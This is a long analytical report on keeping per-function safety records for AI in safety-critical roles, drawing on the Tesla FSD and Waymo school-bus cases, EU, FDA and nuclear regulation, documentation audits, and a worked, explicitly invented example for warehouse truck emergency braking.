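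The 2024 change made the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow instead of red and removed its chime. A driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss the new alert, though making it less intrusive could be reasonable if drivers were getting many false alarms. NHTSA asked for any studies behind the decision and for all material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show what the document recommended or who read it.

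Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites a Reuters report. NHTSA's letter lists public statements that could give drivers a different impression, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Attentive drivers can also need the warning, because several of the crashes involved a vehicle ahead that FSD had lost track of or never detected, and a driver who can see that vehicle may reasonably assume that the software has detected it too.

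Whether a record would have changed Tesla's decisions depends on facts that NHTSA has yet to establish. If Tesla had measured how often the software missed glare, fog and dust, and had accepted the result, a record would only have documented a risk the company already knew about. If Tesla had no such measurements, the evidence entry would have been blank, and someone might have noticed the labelling problem before the fatal crash. A record might also have affected the change to the alert, because someone would have had to show that drivers respond to a silent yellow message as reliably as to a red one with a chime.

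### Waymo and the school buses

The evidence about Waymo's decisions is clearer, because the company had to give dates for them when it recalled its software. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The function is to stop and stay stopped until the bus signals that traffic may pass.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the defect to a feature designed to keep the company's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature caused no known problem of this kind until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what others will do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. The table combines dates from the recall report with later events.

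| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it, the first failure that Waymo attributes to the defect |
| October | Engineers identify the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars |
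| 20 November | The Austin school district asks Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it knew of one incident, from a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered earlier incidents likely. Waymo later linked 12 citations and no collisions to the defect.

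#### Failures after the update

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin district's lawyer wrote of five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence that the failures continued after the update. The district had counted 20 violations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), and 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

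The failure on 12 January had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

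Waymo's recall had addressed the courtesy feature and improved the software in other ways, but testing the software alone would not have revealed that a remote worker could give it the wrong answer. The function depended on both the worker and the car, so a function record would have had to include both.

NHTSA now says most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Its inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine the remedy and the causes of the later failures. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays,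 and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, but failures near buses without cameras may go unnoticed.

#### A disagreement about the criterion

State law prohibits every such pass of a school bus, but it does not specify how a company should test for them or what failure rate would justify taking cars off the road. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports.

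Such a total is hard to compare with Waymo's 24 violations, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses each group met. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. If they had 2,000 encounters a week during the seven weeks of the 12 citations, the cars would have received about one citation per 1,200 encounters. The failure rate could be higher, since some violations bring no citation and some encounters may not require a car to stop.

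The school district wanted Waymo to stay off the roads during school bus hours until it could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused, according to the district. By then the company had finished the update and believed it was sufficient.

Waymo has restricted its service in other cases. In May 2026, it recalled software because its cars could drive into standing water. The remedy was still under development, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). In the meantime, Waymo limited its operations in certain weather. In June, it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another letter from NHTSA (2026).

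#### Whether a record would have helped

Waymo already had much of what a function record should contain, including the affected software versions, the cause and the dates of its decisions. A record could have made a difference at three points.

The first was the August release. If the evidence for stopping at school buses had applied only to the previous version, Waymo would have had to repeat its tests before deploying the new one. Repeating them would have revealed the defect only if a test had kept a car waiting at a bus long enough for the courtesy feature to act. Waymo may have run such tests without encountering the problem.

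The case for a record is stronger for the committee's decision on 30 October. Waymo's engineers knew the cause by then, and the committee decided to correct it, but the recall report lists no restriction on service before the update was complete. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, more than two weeks later. If a record had required a compensatory measure for any function below its criterion, the committee would have had to decide whether to keep the cars away from school buses until the update was complete, and to give a reason if it decided against a restriction.

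By December, Waymo knew that violations had continued after the update, and it kept its service running because it considered its cars safer than human drivers. A written limit on the failure rate would have made Waymo's disagreement with the school district explicit without resolving it.

### How far three cases can support a conclusion

Case reports are strong evidence of how a failure happened. Few engineers would think to test whether a car discards a pedestrian's path when it reclassifies her, or whether behaviour designed as a courtesy to buses leads it to pass one. Once an investigator has described such a mechanism, other companies can test for it. The invented warehouse company could stage approaches with a dummy pushing a trolley and check whether the model alternates between detecting a person and detecting nobody.

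The same reports are weak evidence about what a record would have changed, partly because of hindsight. The missing entry on jaywalking is obvious after the crash in Tempe, but beforehand it would have been one of many, and a reviewer might have spent the available time on another. A fair test is to give engineers the documents from before an incident, without telling them what happened, and see whether they find the gap.

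Case reports also cannot show how common such failures are, because agencies investigate where something has gone wrong. Suppose investigators examined ten failures and found that eight of the companies had no adequate record for the function. If 80% of all comparable companies also lacked one, the finding would not be evidence that records help. If only 40% lacked one, companies without a record would have failed about six times as often as the others. Even then, a poor safety culture might have caused both the missing records and the failures.

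When a record leads someone to keep a vehicle off the road and prevents an accident, an agency usually has nothing to investigate. A company with many sites could measure the benefit of function records by introducing them at randomly chosen sites first. It could then count how often each group of sites kept using a function that an independent test had shown to be below its criterion.

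## What the rules require in writing and what reviewers have found

The invented warehouse company can choose how to organise its function records, but the law requires it or its truck supplier to keep certain documents. Most of these describe a whole product or AI system, so a manufacturer can have every required document without having recorded how often a truck may fail to brake for a person.

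### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an independent body to assess. The act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has four main documentation duties.

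| Duty | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Describe the system's purpose, versions, design, training data, risk management, accuracy and limitations, and include dated and signed test reports |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it automatically records events that help people recognise risks and monitor its operation |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life |
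| Incident reports (Article 73) | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died |

All four cover the AI system as a whole, so the truck's camera system would have one technical file for its three functions. Annex IV calls for an overall expected level of accuracy in relation to the system's intended purpose. The risk management rules give a provider reason to add a separate failure rate for each function and lighting condition, but no article requires this.

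The logging and reporting duties also have a gap for missed detections, a common failure of learned functions. If the model misses a person, the truck has no detection to log, so the miss is recorded only if the truck also saves images. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but an incident counts as serious only if it causes actual harm, such as death or serious injury. If a driver brakes in time for a person the model missed, the provider has nothing to report, although the miss could be the clearest evidence that the function is below its criterion.

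### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The EU amended the act before these duties took effect. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products as a safety component, according to a European Parliament summary. The amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and for somewhat larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

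The term "safety component" now applies to an AI system only if the system is likely to endanger people or damage property, according to the European Parliament's summary. This narrower provision, Article 6(1a), applies from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. Emergency braking should still qualify, since people get hurt when it fails. The drivers' language-model assistant is a harder case, because its supplier could describe it as a convenience even though drivers ask it whether a truck is safe to move.

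Another change matters more for the truck. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the official reason is that applying both laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the recital that calls for "a sectoral approach" to machinery. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

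The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the change. Its article in Social Europe describes a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI system. The confederation argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties like those in the act, and that technical standards cannot fill the gap because they cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

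The gap exists, but it is smaller than the article suggests. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions and keep those data available for one year. For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, its limitations and how the manufacturer tested it. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before sale. If it does not, the truck in the confederation's example might have a log of its software version but no record of the decision that nearly killed someone.

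The Machinery Regulation also defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. This is close to what a single function record covers, although the manufacturer still compiles one technical file per product.

### Medical devices and automated driving

US rules for medical devices recognise functions more explicitly. FDA guidance treats each distinct purpose of a product as a function, so software that stores, transfers and analyses patient data has three functions. The manufacturer still applies for authorisation of a device rather than of a function.

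Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned modifications, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then release an update within the plan without a new application, if the update passes the tests specified in the plan.

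This kind of plan is a good model for the part of a function record that states when old evidence lapses. The truck's manufacturer could specify in advance that it may retrain the model on images of new work clothes, that the new version must pass 598 fresh approaches in each lighting condition without a miss, and that any change of camera falls outside the plan. But the plan covers only the manufacturer's own changes. If the warehouse issues the new clothes without telling the manufacturer, nothing in the plan prompts anyone to test the model.

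Device manufacturers also have to report some failures that hurt nobody. US rules give them 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again. A similar rule for trucks would cover a case where the system failed to detect a person but the driver braked in time, as long as somebody noticed the failure.

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations has prepared a global regulation for automated driving that combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. The unit of assessment is the driving system and its features, such as driving on motorways, each with its own operating conditions. Stopping for a school bus is one of many behaviours within such a feature. The manufacturer can give it a separate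 claim in the safety case and a separate indicator, and Waymo's experience supports doing so. However, a regulator that reads only about the feature as a whole may not see that behaviour.

### What the technical standards add

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products that is the source of the safety performance indicators described earlier, lists many topics that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a tolerable failure rate, so the company must choose one and defend it.

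ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards for road vehicles to AI components. Under it, engineers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and also write requirements for the training and test data. The specification therefore calls for the link between system safety and model performance that Shahbeigi and Hawkins seldom found in concrete form.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers functional safety and AI across industries. It sorts applications by how the AI is involved. At one end, the AI makes decisions within a safety function, and at the other, engineers have separated it well enough that it cannot affect safety. A second scale concerns the technology:

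- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional safety standards in full.
- Class II: they cannot, but additional methods can make up for the difference.
- Class III: no known methods are sufficient.

The truck's detection model makes decisions within a safety function and would at best belong in Class II, so the function record would have to name the additional methods. A technical report contains no requirements that a company can comply with. The responsible committees have been developing a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that is meant to contain such requirements.

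The older functional safety standards are the clearest precedent for keeping a record of each function. Under IEC 61508, engineers specify each safety function separately, with its own integrity level. These standards are much less helpful for showing that a neural network reaches that level.

### A rehearsal with the US nuclear regulator

Few regulators have yet reviewed a full application for AI in a safety role, so some have practised on mock ones. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application, Sandia National Laboratories prepared a method for evaluating it, and the NRC took part as the regulator.

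The application concerned a test facility at Argonne that uses liquid sodium, a coolant in some advanced reactor designs. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes how the facility purifies the sodium. A pump sends a small part of it to a "cold trap", which cools it to just above its freezing point. Impurities dissolve less well at lower temperatures, so they come out of the sodium and stick to a steel mesh. A heat exchanger cools the sodium on its way in and warms it on its way out. The temperature sensors there are on the outside of the pipes, so they don't measure the sodium's temperature directly.

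The software monitors this equipment in three steps:

1. Engineers calibrate a physical model of the system on training data and calculate the uncertainty of the model and the sensors.
2. During operation, the software compares the measurements with the model. A divergence is a symptom of a fault.
3. It combines the symptoms with prior probabilities, which state how common each fault is, and ranks the possible faults in components and sensors by likelihood.

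The evaluators first checked whether the application was ready for review. They used four levels taken from a published maturity model.

| Topic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence; tested on a broad benchmark | Medium confidence; tested on the specific task | High confidence; tested for the end user, with strong estimates of uncertainty |
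| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration; users informed | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Rough mental model | Useful mental model | Accurate mental model |
| Safety and security | Unknown | Known weaknesses, basic guardrails | Measured weaknesses, broad guardrails | High confidence in integrity |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Adapts to user and task |

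These levels work as a checklist for completeness, but they do not show whether a system is good enough. Level 4 for performance means that developers know the performance well, so a monitor known to miss half of all blockages could reach it.

### What the reviewers asked

The second step was the safety evaluation, which led to requests for more information. Vilim and colleagues list 12 themes. Three concern methods, such as how the developers divided their data for training and testing, and two concern behaviour, such as the effect of removing a faulty sensor. The other seven concern deployment:

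- the performance that is acceptable for deployment;
- how to check whether the uncertainty estimates are right;
- how to set the detection threshold;
- how to set the prior probabilities;
- how to decide whether the system needs recalibration in use;
- how it fits in with existing maintenance procedures;
- the logic for deciding that a sensor is faulty.

Some of these seemingly minor details can change which fault the software ranks first. Suppose that either the cold trap is blocked or a temperature sensor is faulty, and that the observed symptom appears in 80% of blockages and 20% of sensor faults. If both faults are equally common, the probability of a blockage is 80%. If sensor faults are ten times as common, that probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 29%, and the software would rank the sensor first. A reviewer therefore needs to know where the prior probabilities came from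 to judge the ranking.

A performance criterion answers the first question on the list. Vilim and colleagues write that the required accuracy "should be derived from how it impacts system safety", but they leave this derivation to future work. They add that the best-performing model might not give the safest system.

With invented numbers, the derivation for the cold trap could be short. Suppose the trap becomes blocked once in ten years on average, routine sampling of the sodium catches nine blockages in ten, and the plant's limit is one undetected blockage in 1,000 years. Sampling alone would leave one undetected blockage in 100 years, so the monitor may miss one in ten of the blockages that sampling misses. Without sampling, it could miss only one in 100 blockages. The same software could therefore be adequate in one plant and inadequate in another, which tests of its accuracy alone would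 not show.

The full report has taken longer than planned. In September 2025, the team expected to publish it in early 2026. The agenda in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a session on the draft on 12 March 2026. The agency planned to issue the report as a research information letter, but NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) did not list it as of 27 August. Until the report is published, outsiders can learn which questions the reviewers asked but not how well the application addressed them.

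### Gaps in the nuclear rules

The NRC also had the Southwest Research Institute check whether the NRC's existing rules and guides suit AI. The institute examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which explain acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. For each, it asked whether a plant could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether the guide explained how to evaluate the result. It found potential gaps in 71 guides, which fall into eight categories described in Nuclear Engineering International.

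| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person performs a task that AI could perform |
| Special computations | The guide does not explain how to evaluate a calculation made with AI |
| Testing before operation | The test programme may leave out AI, including its response to software malfunctions |
| Habitable control rooms | The guide protects people, while a plant that ran itself would mainly need to protect equipment |
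| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do this work |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guide is adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves for certified professionals some tasks that a language model could support |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should still train for tasks that AI has taken over |

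More guides cover periodic testing than any other topic. This makes it awkward to apply nuclear practice to AI, because the presumption that equipment is operable depends on periodic tests. If software takes over testing a pump, the plant needs a record for both the pump's function and the software's.

In its summary of the assessment, the NRC calls its framework "generally sufficient" for AI. The framework can be sufficient in this sense and still have 71 gaps, since a rule can permit AI without helping an applicant to justify it. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that without guidance, both applicants and evaluators find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. The working group preferred new guidance, ranging from desk guides for staff to a single guide on AI for all uses. Its least preferred options were revising guides one by one, relying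 on standards from professional bodies, leaving everything as it is, and making new regulations. According to the assessment, existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps.

### The international exercise on real-time monitoring

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) held a similar rehearsal with several countries in its Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab. Participants considered AI that detects anomalies in a plant's data in real time. Over two workshops, they worked through a mock case for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). About 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025, as OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports.

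They concluded that explainable AI helps to justify a system's safety but is not enough where failure would have serious consequences. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that systems must give quantifiable justifications that an auditor can check. For high-stakes decisions, participants wanted independent layers of protection, such as a physical model or fixed rules to corroborate the AI's output. They also wanted independent checks of the training data and tight limits that keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

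An explanation lets an operator check an alarm, but when a monitor misses a fault, the operator gets neither an alarm nor an explanation.

The participants' agreement is informed opinion about a hypothetical case, and nobody tested whether the recommended measures make a plant safer. Their agreement carries some weight because they included both people who apply for approval and people who grant it. The NEA recommends that working groups next write guidance on verification, managing the remaining risk and common terms for describing data.

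### What audits of published documents have found

Audits of real documentation have mostly covered medical devices and general-purpose models, because regulators and developers publish some of the documentation for these systems. The table gives results from five audits.

| Audit | Sample | Missing from the published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* | 130 devices authorised by the FDA | Size of the test sample for 45%; evaluation at more than one site for 72% |
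| Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* | 692 devices authorised by the FDA | Age of the people studied for 82%; race or ethnicity for 96% |
| van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021), *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* | 100 products on sale in Europe | Peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64% |
| Liang and colleagues (2024), *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* | 32,111 descriptions of models on the platform Hugging Face | A section on evaluation for about 85%; on limitations for about 83% |
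| Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), *The 2025 AI Agent Index* | 30 AI agents | Results of the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 |

A missing sample size is a serious omission, because a reader who knows only that a device found 95% of tumours cannot tell whether it was tested on 20 patients or 2,000. Among the devices for which Wu and colleagues found a sample size, the median was 300. Even if all 300 patients in a study had the disease and the device missed none, the result would support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 1%.

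The audits covered only public documentation, which is less than what exists. FDA reviewers see a full application, but the audits of FDA devices used public summaries. Europe does not publish the technical files, so van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for scientific papers instead. Manufacturers may therefore have evidence that the audits could not see, but a hospital choosing a device often cannot judge from public documents whether the test patients resembled its own, and would have to ask the manufacturer or run its own test. The Hugging Face figures have a different limit, because many of the models there are hobby projects that nobody uses for anything dangerous.

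None of the five audits checked whether a document stated a tolerable failure rate for each function or recorded decisions about degraded conditions, so they don't show how common such records are.

### The objection that records become paperwork

Engineers who have worked with safety documentation often doubt that more of it makes anyone safer. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, distinguish the activities an organisation carries out in the name of safety from the actual prevention of harm, and argue that an organisation can do more of the first without improving the second.

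The best-known example is the British patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed less than two years earlier, was supposed to find hazards of this kind. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. When the contractor handed the work over, more than 40% of the hazards were still "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but the customer accepted it.

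Leveson (2011) notes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Better formatting would not remove this tendency. A shift supervisor who signs a function record could show the same bias if they also have to meet a delivery target.

Language models may make the problem worse. Smeatham and Sefta (2025) list generating safety documents among the applications the RegLab pilot examined. When software can produce a fluent 200-page file in an hour, its length and polish are no longer evidence that somebody thought about the hazards.

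Anyone who counted the open hazards in the Nimrod documents could see that the work was unfinished, but an open hazard did not restrict the aircraft's use. The invented company can add a restriction for each gap in its evidence, so that a truck with no valid evidence for dim light may not enter a dim aisle. This gives people a reason to fill the gap with a test result, even a poor one, so someone who is not responsible for deliveries should approve the evidence.

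A second reply is to write less where little is at stake. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes an approach the NRC has explored for monitoring software. The degree of scrutiny depends on how important the equipment is for safety, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, what happens if it fails, and how proven the technology is. By the same logic, the warehouse company would keep a full record for emergency braking and none for the software that plans the trucks' battery charging, unless that software can also affect the brakes.

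Neither reply helps if the record is wrong about the machine. At the meeting where Iyengar spoke, two engineers from the supplier Curtiss-Wright described an oil pump that a plant's control system showed as running. The pump had stopped soon after someone switched it on, without setting off an alarm. Monitoring software flagged a rise of about 20 degrees Fahrenheit in the oil temperature, and staff who went to look found the pump stopped.

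The company can guard against this by comparing its records with the trucks. Suppose the records list a reduced speed limit for all 50 trucks, but five run without it. If an inspector checks ten trucks at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is 69%. Checking 20 trucks raises the chance to 93% and would take perhaps a day.

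## A complete record for one function, worked through

The warehouse company can now write the record for its trucks' emergency braking. The record refers to the manufacturer's legally required documents instead of repeating them, so that a supervisor can read it all in a few minutes. The company and all names, dates and test results below are invented.

### The record before anything goes wrong

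| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Detect a person in the truck's path and brake if the driver does not |
| Hazard | The truck hits a person, who may die or be permanently disabled |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, on marked routes, at up to 3 metres per second, in full light (at least 200 lux) or dim light (50 to 200 lux) |
| Criterion | Probability of failure on demand of at most 0.005 in each lighting condition, with 95% confidence |
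| System version | Software 4.2, with the fingerprint of its file; part numbers of camera and lens |
| Supporting parts | Control software, brakes, runtime monitor, warehouse lighting |
| Decision-maker | Safety engineer, by name |
| Restrictions | None |
| Expiry | Six months after the last full test, or earlier if an assumption fails |

Lux is a unit of illumination. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The limit of 0.005 comes from the company's decision to tolerate at most 0.1 serious injuries a year.

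The evidence needs a table of its own, because a plain list would make a strong test and a weak one look alike.

| Evidence | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Staged approaches with clear lenses | No misses in 1,670 approaches at 167 sites, in each lighting condition | Main support, for the dummies and positions in the test plan |
| Audit of encounters in which the driver braked | The model detected the person in time in all 598 | Some support, but it leaves out people whom the driver overlooked |
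| Brake tests on all 50 trucks | Longest stop from full speed: 3.0 metres | Strong for braking distance, none for detection |
| Replay of old recordings | Version 4.2 missed nobody whom version 4.1 had detected | Little, since a replay can only rule out a bad update |
| Developer's test on single images | Recall of 0.97 | None, since the criterion concerns whole encounters |
| Driver's report | The model marked a kneeling colleague late, and the driver braked | Counts against the function; engineers then added kneeling dummies to the staged approaches |

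One way to set these weights is to remove an item and check whether the conclusion still holds. It holds without the replay, but without the staged approaches, the other five items together could not show that the trucks meet the limit.

The next table lists what must remain true for the evidence to apply. Reopening the record means somebody must make a new determination before the company relies on the old evidence again.

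| Assumption | How the company checks it | What reopens the record |
|---|---|---|
| The lens is clear | Runtime monitor on each truck | The lamp stays on after the driver wipes the lens, or somebody reports damage |
| The software is version 4.2 | Each truck compares the fingerprint when it starts | Any difference |
| The brakes work as tested | Weekly stop from full speed | A stop longer than 3.0 metres |
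| Dim aisles have at least 50 lux | Monthly readings with a light meter | Any lower reading |
| People dress like the dummies in the tests | The purchasing department reports new work clothes before issuing them | Any new colour or garment |
| The fleet has about 200 demands a year | Count of automatic stops for people, plus known misses | More than 65 demands in a quarter |
| The tests covered the situations that occur in use | Audits and drivers' reports | A single missed demand |

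The threshold of 65 demands per quarter is a compromise. The company expects 50, and the count would exceed 65 by chance alone in about 2% of quarters.

The expiry date is there for changes that nobody thought to list. Suppose such a change raises the failure rate to 2%, four times the limit. On average it will begin halfway between two full tests, so with yearly tests it would go unnoticed for six months, during which the fleet has 100 demands and misses two. Testing every six months would reduce that to one miss but add about 100 hours of testing a year. Godbole and colleagues describe work at fixed intervals, regardless of the equipment's condition, as a limitation of traditional nuclear test programmes, and they expect continuous monitoring to help. Monitoring could let the company test the brakes less often, but it cannot replace the expiry date, because a monitor only checks for changes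 that somebody anticipated.

### Haze on ten lenses

On 3 May, a mechanic finds a grey haze on a truck's lens that she cannot wipe off. A new cleaning fluid has damaged the coating. She inspects all 50 trucks and finds haze on ten, all of which had been cleaned with that fluid. None of their warning lamps had come on, because engineers had set the monitor's thresholds using thicker smears.

The shift supervisor takes the ten trucks out of service the same day. The evidence in the record came from clear lenses, so nothing yet supports relying on these trucks. The company has also adopted the nuclear rule against leaving equipment in use while it is "under review".

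The safety engineer then approves a test plan. The ten trucks will make 700 approaches in each lighting condition, 70 per truck, with the dummy in a new position each time. The plan allows no misses and includes a check after 300 approaches. By then the trucks have missed the dummy twice in dim light, so the dim-light test can no longer succeed and the testers stop it.

| Lighting | Approaches | Misses | Measured failure rate | 95% upper bound | Criterion shown to be met? |
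|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 700 | 0 | 0% | 0.43% | Yes |
| Dim | 300 | 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% | No |

The bound of 2.1% is the failure rate at which 300 approaches would produce two or fewer misses only 5% of the time. On 10 May, the safety engineer enters this determination:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Degraded condition | Haze on the lenses of ten trucks, listed by number; the other 40 lenses are clear |
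| Full light | Criterion met; the ten trucks may run at normal speed |
| Dim light | Criterion not shown to be met; the ten trucks may not enter dim aisles |
| Basis | 0 misses in 700 approaches (bound 0.43%) and 2 in 300 (bound 2.1%), against a limit of 0.5% |
| Compensatory measure | Dispatchers give the ten trucks work only in fully lit aisles; an inspector checks this on every shift |
| Limit of validity | Haze no thicker than on the lenses tested, which a mechanic checks weekly with a printed test card |
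| Correction | The company stops using the fluid today and fits new lenses by 28 May; a truck without one by then stops |
| End of the restriction | The trucks pass a new test in both lighting conditions with the new lenses |
| Decision | Name, safety engineer, 10 May |
| Dissent | One, attached |

The wording for dim light is deliberate. A truck exactly at the limit would have two or more misses in 300 approaches about 44% of the time, so the hazed trucks may well be good enough. The company bars them because it has not shown that they are. Even 300 approaches without a miss would not have shown it, since the bound would still have been 1.0%.

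The company considers lowering the speed to 2 metres per second but decides against it. At 3 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, a truck needs 3.0 metres to stop. In the two misses, it detected the dummy at 2.4 and 1.9 metres. At 2 metres per second it needs only 1.7 metres, so it would have stopped both times. But the engineer would be choosing that speed to fit the two misses, and 300 successes at the new speed would still support a bound of only 1.0%. To justify the lower speed, the company would have to run 598 new approaches at 2 metres per second without a miss. That would take about 50 hours, and the new lenses are less than three weeks away.

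The engineer should also record a weakness in the determination, which is that it treats ten trucks as one group. The bound of 0.43% applies to their average failure rate. For a single truck, 70 approaches without a miss show only that it fails on fewer than about 4% of demands. Testing only the truck with the thickest haze would have covered the other nine if more haze always makes detection worse, but nobody had established that. Using the average is defensible here because the company derived its limit from injuries across a fleet and the trucks will have the hazed lenses for less than three weeks.

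The company's other two records also need determinations. Haze might make the model mistake a shadow for a person, so engineers have to count needless stops on the same trucks. The warning function has a clearer problem, since the lamp stayed off on all ten trucks. Its record needs to list haze among the conditions the monitor cannot detect, at least until engineers change the thresholds.

### The same determination with the trials pooled

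A hurried engineer might have written this instead:

> On 10 May, ten lenses had haze. A test of 1,000 approaches produced 2 misses, a failure rate of 0.2%. This meets the criterion, which sets a limit of 0.5%. The trucks will return to normal use, and the lenses will be replaced at the next service.

Every number in this entry is correct, but the conclusion is wrong. The engineer compared the measured miss rate with the limit, but the criterion requires 95% confidence, so the comparison should have used the upper bound on that rate. For two misses in 1,000 approaches, the upper bound is 0.63%, so even the pooled result does not meet the limit.

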